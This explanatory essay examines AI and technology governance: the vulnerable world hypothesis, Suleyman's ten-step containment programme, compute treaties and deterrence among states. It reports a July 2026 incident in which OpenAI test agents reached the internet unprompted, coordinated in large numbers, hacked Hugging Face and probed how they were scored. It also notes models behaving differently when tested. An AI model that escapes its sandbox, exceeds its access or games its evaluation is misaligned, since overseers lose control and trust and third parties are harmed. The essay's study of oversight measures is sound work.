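The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning people. If scientists decide separately whether to publish a dangerous result, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows, even if most think it unwise. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

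### Who would speak for humanity?

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to framing humanity's survival as a matter of security in this debate. They mainly discuss the work of Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who wanted to build a policy framework around the survival of humanity. But they describe the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where such thinking may lead. They draw on securitisation theory, which holds that presenting something as a threat to survival helps legitimise exceptional measures that would otherwise be hard to justify.

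One of their worries is who gets to define humanity and its interests. States have often used violence in the name of civilisation, and a global security body might in practice serve the countries that are already powerful. They also think the move from threats to risks removes a limit on what governments may do. A threat comes from somebody who is about to cause harm, while a risk is only a condition that makes future harm possible. Such conditions exist everywhere, so a state that tries to secure against all of them could keep extending its powers indefinitely.

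In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković replies that this objection misunderstands the argument, because the measures Bostrom suggests increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. The reply only partly succeeds, because Bostrom describes the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance, not the measures themselves, as "roughly proportional" to the hypothesis's probability. The measures may not scale down with the reason for them, since a surveillance system that misses a third of the population may be useless against a weapon that needs only one user.

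Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to resolve international disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. It doesn't support general control over people's lives or general authority over states. However, he also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory be enough. He is describing what the argument permits, not recommending it, but this is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear, and an arrangement could meet his conditions for safety without being legitimate.

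Their objection doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. If anyone could make a weapon that kills millions, it would be dangerous whatever words people used to discuss it. The objection is stronger against the claim that such a danger justifies a particular authority. Anyone who argues this needs to explain who would hold the power and how others could remove them.

### Which capabilities, and which people?

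Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, adds his own proposals to the argument. He thinks the urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. New technologies develop from existing ones through steps that engineers can trace, so researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches in advance. He argues that a good mechanic does not need to monitor every part of a car because she knows how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail.

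This would help a lot if it worked, because society could then aim its controls at the dangerous technologies. Bostrom already assumes we have some of this knowledge when he recommends slowing down particular technologies. But the same knowledge could also help someone who wants to find a black ball, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself create danger by producing harmful information. Ćirković concedes that the task may look impossibly complex, but answers that people have wrongly called many technologies impossible. That is a fair reply, though it isn't evidence that this one will succeed.

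He also asks who would want to devastate civilisation, and why. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and names this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If real people respond similarly, surveillance could create a vicious circle in which repression makes more people want revenge on the world, and the state responds with more repression.

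The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ćirković cites scholars on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but gives no data on people who have actually attempted mass killing. Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy. And if, as Bostrom estimates, halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the risk only slightly, doubling their number should also increase it only slightly. The vicious circle would matter most if repression multiplied their number many times over, or if only a small group still had the weapon and the state had just given its members a reason to hate the state.

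### When the protection is the danger

A world government with these powers could cause a catastrophe of its own. To guard against civilization-destroying technologies for centuries, it would have to stay in power that long, which would give it a reason to treat its opponents as a danger to humanity. It might also hold back harmless inventions that threatened its position. Governments have caused some of the worst mass killings and famines in history within their own borders, and a world government's victims would have no other country to flee to.

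A government may also be unwilling to solve a collective problem that it has the power to solve. Many states could stop subsidising farming in ways that damage the environment, but they don't, because the farmers who benefit are better organised than the public that pays. A world government would have more money to distribute to such groups, and it might fail to prevent catastrophe, which was the reason for creating it.

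Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people timid and conventional. A world government that fell to a bad ideology or a special interest might end political progress permanently, because it would never have to allow an experiment that could prove it wrong. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Quoting him in favour of the panopticon without this qualification misrepresents him, although his policy summary does say that a general capacity to deal with mass destruction by individuals would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

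Another objection is that vaccines or protective equipment could make surveillance unnecessary. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that if these would prevent the disaster, the technology was never a black ball, because a black ball by definition makes devastation extremely likely under present arrangements. This is logically sound, but the more defences a technology must overcome to count as a black ball, the less likely it is that any real technology is one.

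### Can anyone find out whether the hypothesis is true?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make their own destruction nearly inevitable. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without arguing for it. In his view, the central question is whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe.

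No ordinary experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent, and how dangerous each one is depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Even if a disaster happened, it would not show that one had been nearly inevitable.

To explain why a safe past is poor evidence of a safe future, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example is only an illustration. Still, it shows a weakness in the plan to map dangerous technologies, because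 on this planet the research that reveals the danger also removes the main obstacle to it. Nielsen suspects that something similar happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired some founders of the leading companies.

He finds the panopticon repellent but does not want to dismiss surveillance out of hand. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee freedoms at least as good as today's and still detect catastrophic plans. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where those are possible. He observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there should be easy improvements. Bostrom has a similar idea for a system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and reveals only the information each decision requires.

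Neither of them has a finished design, and the hardest part may not be technical. Cryptography can stop one official from opening a file alone, but it can't stop a future government from replacing the system or forcing all the independent parties to agree. Nielsen himself is extremely uneasy that technological solutions to technological problems keep moving power towards the people who build the technology.

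### What a modest probability supports

If the hypothesis is only somewhat probable, Bostrom's argument gives a real but limited reason for stronger policing and global governance, which has to be weighed against the objections. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an easily misused black ball will appear this century and cause devastation, and that universal surveillance would prevent half of such disasters. Surveillance would then lower the chance of devastation by five percentage points. If it also raised the chance of an equally bad and lasting tyranny by more than five points, it would do more harm than good, even before counting the loss of privacy.

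The 10 per cent in that example is not the probability of the hypothesis. The hypothesis covers accidents, wars and pollution as well as misuse by individuals, and its "at some point" could be centuries away. The case for mass surveillance depends on the probability that a weapon individuals can use will arrive within the period in question and that no milder measure can control it. This must be lower, perhaps much lower, than the probability that some black ball exists.

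Bostrom's strongest argument against waiting is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be hours or days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this means creating the machinery of a police state and hoping that nobody turns it on. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. That could be true, but only if the project stays careful for as long as the system exists, and he gives no reason to expect that.

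The case for narrower measures is much stronger. Bostrom suggests starting with them: background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, protection for whistleblowers, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order so that not everyone owns a machine for it. Controlling access to the most dangerous AI capabilities is a similar measure. These measures reduce the number of people who can cause a disaster, or the chance that one of them will, while that number is still small enough for the reduction to matter. They would not stop every black ball, but they leave most people unwatched, and a government could repeal them if it later found them unnecessary.

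## What would a programme to contain AI consist of?

Suleyman's programme for AI consists mostly of narrower measures like these. It has ten steps, which he pictures as circles around the technology. The innermost involves the engineers working on a model, and the outer ones bring in companies, governments and finally the public. He drew on the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who wants to contain engineered pandemics by delaying them, detecting them early and defending against them. According to the P2P Foundation's summary, governments share responsibility with companies even for the first two steps.

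| Step | Who acts | Means | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Developers and governments | Safety research, testing before release, a reliable off switch | Accidents and loss of control |
| 2. Audits | Outside inspectors | Access to models, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave | False or mistaken claims that a model is safe |
| 3. Choke points | States and chip suppliers | Limits on advanced chips and cloud computing | Capabilities spreading before defences are ready |
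| 4. Makers | Critics of AI | Building systems themselves | Safeguards that come too late or don't work in practice |
| 5. Businesses | Founders and investors | Company structures that combine profit with a social purpose | Profit overriding safety |
| 6. Governments | States | Technical staff, licences, new taxes, retraining | Rules that officials cannot enforce, hardship from lost jobs |
| 7. Alliances | Groups of states | A treaty and an international audit body | Races between states |
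| 8. Culture | Researchers and engineers | Openness about failures | The same mistake happening twice |
| 9. Movements | The public | Political pressure | Companies and officials letting the other steps lapse |
| 10. Coherence | Everyone above | Making the steps support one another | Gaps between separate programmes |

### Safety, audits and choke points

As a first step, Suleyman wants an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". He also wants the law to require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. No government runs anything on that scale in late 2026. The nearest thing is what developers do under their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared these policies in its 2025 report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that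 12 developers' policies covered accountability, but only nine covered how often to test a model.

Audits should tell outsiders whether such safeguards work. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Suleyman said the law should make developers disclose the size of their latest model and prevent models from coaching people to make weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the current system as relying on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited independent validation, and warns that models may behave differently when tested. OpenAI now accepts part of the case for audits. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests preparing for compulsory audits, before and after release, of a few models that pose national security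 risks.

Choke points are places in the supply chain that a few firms dominate. Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. The United States has used these choke points since 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

Suleyman doesn't expect such limits to last, but he counts delay as a gain because regulators and defenders can use the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $1 billion today and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A group with $1 million could afford to train one in a little over six years. If chip controls slowed the decline so that the cost only halved each year, the group would have to wait about ten. The extra years help much only if people use them to repair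 the weaknesses the model would exploit. The delay disappears if a developer publishes the model or somebody steals it, because the group no longer has to train one.

Suleyman has therefore argued against publishing every new generation of frontier models. When a critic compared this to stopping rain by catching it in one's hands, he called it "a very good rebuttal", but said people still needed to discuss the problem. The 80,000 Hours summary of his programme replaces coherence, the book's tenth step, with advice not to rely too much on delay and to look for a more stable arrangement. This advice is sensible and fits the book's reasons for wanting time.

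### Critics, companies and governments

Suleyman thinks critics of technology put too much faith in opinion pieces and theoretical frameworks for oversight, and that they would be more credible if they built things. But by building, they may speed up what worries them. Wiblin raised this with him in 2023, when Suleyman ran Inflection AI and expected to train a model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Suleyman replied that the spread of power was a greater danger than the models themselves, that others would build them anyway, and that taking part let him influence the rules. The second reason is weak because every developer can give it, and if they all act on it, they create the race they call inevitable.

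Some critics work inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers have asked for the "tools" to slow down. Their request suggests that they have little control over the pace of development, even though they build the systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken the fifth step in legal form. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It is doubtful that this makes much difference under pressure. Suleyman and his co-founders spent years trying to win DeepMind more independence from Google, its owner, and failed. According to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience*, he now says that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade. Whoever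 supplies that much money will expect a say in how the company behaves.

He wants governments to build AI as well as regulate it, so that officials don't have to take a developer's word for what a system can do. He also wants them to license advanced systems, tax capital and automation, and pay for retraining. Governments have made uneven progress. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz explains in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would make safety frameworks and incident reports a federal matter. Neither measure requires a licence to train a frontier model.

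Crews (2026) thinks this step is the dangerous one. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, he argues that governments are more likely than private firms to misuse AI. He also thinks that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships favour a few dominant companies, while compliance costs hurt small ones most. He is criticising OpenAI's proposals, but the point also applies to Suleyman's licences. Licensing only the largest training runs would spare most small firms, but it would still protect the incumbents from any challenger that grew large enough to need a licence.

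### Treaties, culture and the public

For the seventh step, Suleyman wants his generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty, with an AI Audit Authority to monitor developers and states. No such body exists. Suleyman himself describes one of the obstacles. Western defence officials tell him that China regulates civilian AI strictly but accepts no meaningful limits where national security is at stake. OpenAI suggests something more modest, a network of national AI institutes that would share information about risks and coordinate their tests.

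The eighth step is for engineers to report failures quickly so that others can avoid them. OpenAI proposes a system for reporting failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities. This would help, but a reporting rule can't make people look for problems they would rather not find.

As for movements, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports nationwide protests against data centres in the United States in July 2026. People may object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, so the protesters were not necessarily asking for containment. The same newsletter describes two open letters, one calling for control over the pace of AI development and the other defending open-weight models, so more public involvement would not lead everyone to support the containment Suleyman wants.

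He insists on coherence because no measure is enough on its own. An audit can show that a model is dangerous but can't stop the developer from releasing it. A licensing authority can stop the release, but only in one country. A treaty could extend licensing to other countries if someone could detect cheating. Choke points make cheating easier to detect, but only while the chips remain scarce.

Some measures work as separate barriers. If three barriers each stop 80 per cent of dangerous events and fail independently, fewer than one event in a hundred gets past all three. But commercial rivalry could weaken all of them at once, and many more events would then get through. Other measures depend on one another, as when a treaty needs inspectors and the inspectors need tests that work. If each of those three has an 80 per cent chance of working, the arrangement works only about half the time.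 So a longer list of measures isn't automatically safer, because it depends on whether each new measure adds a barrier or another thing that has to go right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident tested the first two steps. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of unreleased models in an environment meant to contain them. Without being asked to, the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. The American congressman Ted Lieu says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a statement from his office, that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

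METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Future of Life Institute reported early on that the aim was to steal answers and do better on the test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. METR's account is probably more accurate because it came later and rests on a study of the agents' reasoning.

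This was a basic failure of technical safety. Suleyman had reserved confinement for extreme cases such as rogue malware, and a model being tested for its hacking skills seems to be such a case. Yet the confinement failed, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

The incident also complicates the case for audits. The test created a danger, and a score is less informative if the system being tested has been trying to gain access to the scoring. An inspector who examined only products ready for release would have missed these models, since OpenAI had not released them. Audits therefore need to cover what developers do with models internally. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring reports on the risks of internal use.

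According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, Anthropic then examined its own models and found that several of them, too, had earlier hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments. Anthropic's search and disclosure were a good sign for the eighth step, though they came only after OpenAI's failure had become public. OpenAI said it would monitor its internal agents more closely, strengthen its security and slow its research. In August it paused any internal use of its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security standards, because Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model in September.

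### Suleyman at Microsoft

In 2023 Suleyman thought AI that pursues its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years. He complained to Wiblin that an obsession with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had distracted policymakers from misuse. By November 2025 he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft, and he wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee that superintelligence would be safe.

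His use of "containment" has also shifted. In the essay it means securing and controlling the AI system itself, much closer to researchers' narrow sense of the term. He distinguishes it from alignment, making a system "care" enough about people not to harm them. Because a superintelligent system could keep improving itself, he thinks people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

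According to the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*, he also thinks containment, meaning firm limits on what a system can do, has to come before work on alignment. This order makes sense because developers may be wrong about what a system will try to do, and the mistake is easier to survive if the system has little power to act.

His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that work on particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. His main example is medicine, where he says a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent. A specialist system like this may well be easier to contain, since diagnosing patients doesn't require sending emails or writing software. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, and it is hard to see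 how that could be limited to particular problems.

Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. In December 2025 Suleyman went further, telling Bloomberg that the company would abandon any system that threatened to "run away from us", according to TelecomTalk. The promise is worth having, but Microsoft would decide for itself whether a system had reached that point, and competition gives it reasons to overlook the danger. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presents the new team as a sign that Microsoft wants to catch up in the race, and Suleyman concedes in his essay that less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely.

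### What the critics say

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of Suleyman's proposals naive, and their main example is his Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson between putting a man on the Moon and lifting people out of poverty. The Moon landing was a daunting engineering problem. They think AI safety is more like poverty, a "wicked problem", which usually means one that people can't agree how to define and never finish solving. Suleyman in effect concedes much of this when he later says that containment has to go on in perpetuity, since Apollo was over once the astronauts had landed and come home.

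Still, parts of AI safety are engineering. Keeping an agent inside a test environment is a fairly well-defined task, and more money and skill would probably have helped in July. But an Apollo programme would not settle whether a company spends enough time on that task before the next test, because that depends on the company's incentives.

Air University's reviewer, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, considers most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost, though he thinks they are a useful starting point for discussion. His objection about cost seems weaker than the one about bureaucracy, because Apollo cost more than $250 billion in today's money, roughly what Suleyman expects a single company to need to stay at the frontier.

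Mitcham and Fuchs also ask who is supposed to carry out the programme. They point out that when Suleyman writes about what "we" must do, he sometimes means the authors, sometimes AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no functioning "we" exists, and his answer is "let's build one" through popular movements. That makes the rest of the programme depend on one of its least developed parts. But containment has not always needed humanity to act together. As with CFCs, it may be enough to persuade governments and a few manufacturers, so the objection is less serious for controls on training than for controls on models that anyone can download.

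The *Joint Force Quarterly* reviewers Khooshabeh and Underwood think a technology that spreads so widely calls for international cooperation rather than stronger nation-states. Suleyman has a partial reply, since he includes treaties among his steps and writes that not even a group of governments can contain technology alone. In the interview with Wiblin, he defends the state as a "shackled Leviathan", strong enough to keep order and redistribute wealth but itself constrained. A treaty also needs governments that can enforce it on their own companies, so stronger states and more cooperation are not really alternatives.

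Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2023, finds the ten steps generally sensible but doubts that politicians will take them. He thinks governments may manage to contain only the damage.

### Playbooks for when containment fails

OpenAI has proposed "model containment playbooks" for that situation, meaning coordinated plans for limiting the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems. The proposal appears in its April 2026 policy paper, most of which concerns the economy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) quotes the paper's aim of containing such systems "once they have been released into the world". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes all the company's ideas as "early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses by June.

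In its own summary of the 20 ideas, OpenAI names nobody who would have the authority to carry out a playbook. Who could act depends largely on where the system is running:

- **On the developer's servers.** The developer can shut it down without asking anyone. A government would need a legal power to order this if the developer refused.
- **On other people's machines.** Each owner can disconnect their own. The developer generally can't break into those machines without committing a crime, even to remove its own model, and a government can compel only the owners within its reach.
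- **On thousands of private computers, after somebody has published the model.** Nobody can switch it off. The authorities can ask websites to stop hosting it, warn likely targets and repair weak points.

The kill switch that Lieu called for after the July attack would help most in the first case, and the playbooks in the other two, where several companies and governments would have to act quickly with none of them in charge.

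They would also have to agree on when to begin. RAND finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is difficult. It involved hundreds of agents and a real victim, but it was not a catastrophe, and officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether to shut down anything beyond the test.

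China has gone further towards a plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted for AI a four-stage framework that the country already uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. It says much technical work remains and suggests adding tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and safeguards that officials and developers have planned in advance. People would then at least know when to act. The Chinese state leads the system, so it is also clearer who would be in command, though citizens would have little say in how officials used the power.

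Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* asks whether OpenAI is sincere in proposing audits and playbooks, given its record of lobbying against regulation. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) treats the company's motives as one of the main questions about its paper. Bad motives wouldn't make a playbook useless, but they are a reason not to let developers write it alone, because a developer could define an emergency so narrowly that nobody would ever declare one.

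Governments would do better to settle these powers before anyone needs them. Chatham House, a British think tank, observes that crises tend to activate existing arrangements and seldom produce new ones. A government without a lawful way to order a shutdown may hesitate while the damage spreads, or stretch a law written for something else. A narrow power, with a named official, a time limit and court review of each use, would be much easier to agree on beforehand.

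## Should states restrict advanced AI, deter rivals from building it, or adapt to it?

A government that can order a shutdown at home still has to decide how to respond to AI built abroad. It could agree with other countries to restrict the most advanced systems. It could threaten to sabotage any rival that seeks dominance through AI. Or it could accept that powerful AI will spread and invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses. Each strategy depends on assumptions that could be false, and all of them depend on how quickly new capabilities spread. One measure of that speed is how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading companies' closed models.

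### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combined many tests into one index. For each day, they took the best open model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher than the best model on the earlier date, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

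The true lag may well be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Newer figures differ on the size of the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia, and American developers are making it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. The same article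 gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on an index where the leading closed model has 65. A large gap in points and a short gap in days can both be right, because a sudden advance at the frontier widens the points gap immediately, while the gap in days grows only as time passes.

Open models have also been catching up at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with a lag of a few months, since the strongest models now improve significantly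 in that time.

### Restriction by agreement

The most detailed proposal for restriction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that it has to be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

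The treaty would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 66 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with that much computation.

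To verify this, the coalition would first have to find the world's advanced chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because so few companies make them. Owners would then have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running approved ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of this checking.

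A cluster at the 16-chip limit would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming each H100 sustains 10^15 operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision. A small hidden cluster would therefore be a slow way to break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the rules for medium-sized runs would be much harder to enforce.

Limiting computation would not work for long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, and taking Epoch's figure for the computation used to train GPT-5, a developer could train a model of similar ability within the 10^24 limit after a little under four years. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough, and Scher and colleagues don't think monitoring ordinary computers would be morally desirable even if it were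 possible. They therefore want to prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

Restricting research is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm may be only a few pages of code and is much harder to detect than a data centre. MIRI expects it to help that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. MIRI's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how to check compliance but leaves open which research to forbid. A vague definition would give governments wide discretion over what scientists may study, and a narrow one would leave room for the discoveries that the treaty is meant to prevent. If someone found a way to train dangerous models on a handful of chips, the treaty would fail even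 if every state complied.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise AI infrastructure. They reply that the present course is worse, because it may leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it. If it is far off, the treaty would give governments surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might not have happened for a long time.

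Its authors acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. But they warn against waiting too long. If somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. That would be much more intrusive, and the treaty doesn't provide for it. It may be impossible if the developer has published the model.

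### What a pause buys if open models are exempt

Many of the people who build AI support something milder. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, AI workers ask the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They don't ask for a slowdown now. Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

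Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supports the letter's request and argues that it will be too late to coordinate if nobody lays the groundwork first. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want outside help. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone could lose its place to a rival.

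Any such tool would have to deal with open-weight models, and an exemption for them is a realistic possibility. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even Anthropic, which warns that open-weight models can be misused, has said it never advocated banning them.

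Suppose the leading companies stopped at today's level while open developers, four months behind, continued at their current pace. The open developers would reach today's frontier in four months, just as they would have without the pause. The pause would therefore not delay public access to that level of ability, and it would delay the first appearance of anything more advanced by only four months.

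The pause would gain more time if open developers depend on the leaders, as they do when they distil closed models or copy published methods. The table shows how long open models would take to reach the frozen frontier if their developers kept their present pace or slowed to half of it.

| Assumed lag | At full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months | 6 months |
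| 4 months (Epoch, general ability) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6–7 months (Epoch, hacking) | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |
| 9 months (the estimate in Tom's Hardware) | 9 months | 18 months |

Half speed is a guess, and the pause could instead speed up open developers. Customers who wanted better models would have to get them from those developers, who would then have more money for chips and staff.

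Some open developers exercise restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks adds little to a six-month lag, and people who download a model can often remove its safeguards.

A pause with this exemption would therefore gain only months, which might be worthwhile if people used them well. A longer delay would have to cover open models too. MIRI's treaty would cover them, since it limits training regardless of how the developer plans to use the model. Epoch estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much compute as the treaty would allow. But many of the leading open developers are Chinese, so American law alone could not secure the longer delay.

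### Deterrence

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect rival states to restrain one another without that much trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no major power would accept a rival's approach to superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it could succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

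*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation. A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its computers or power supply. Bombing the data centre would be close to the last step. If each side knew the other could do these things, neither would see much point in trying to dominate. The paper also proposes tight controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter.

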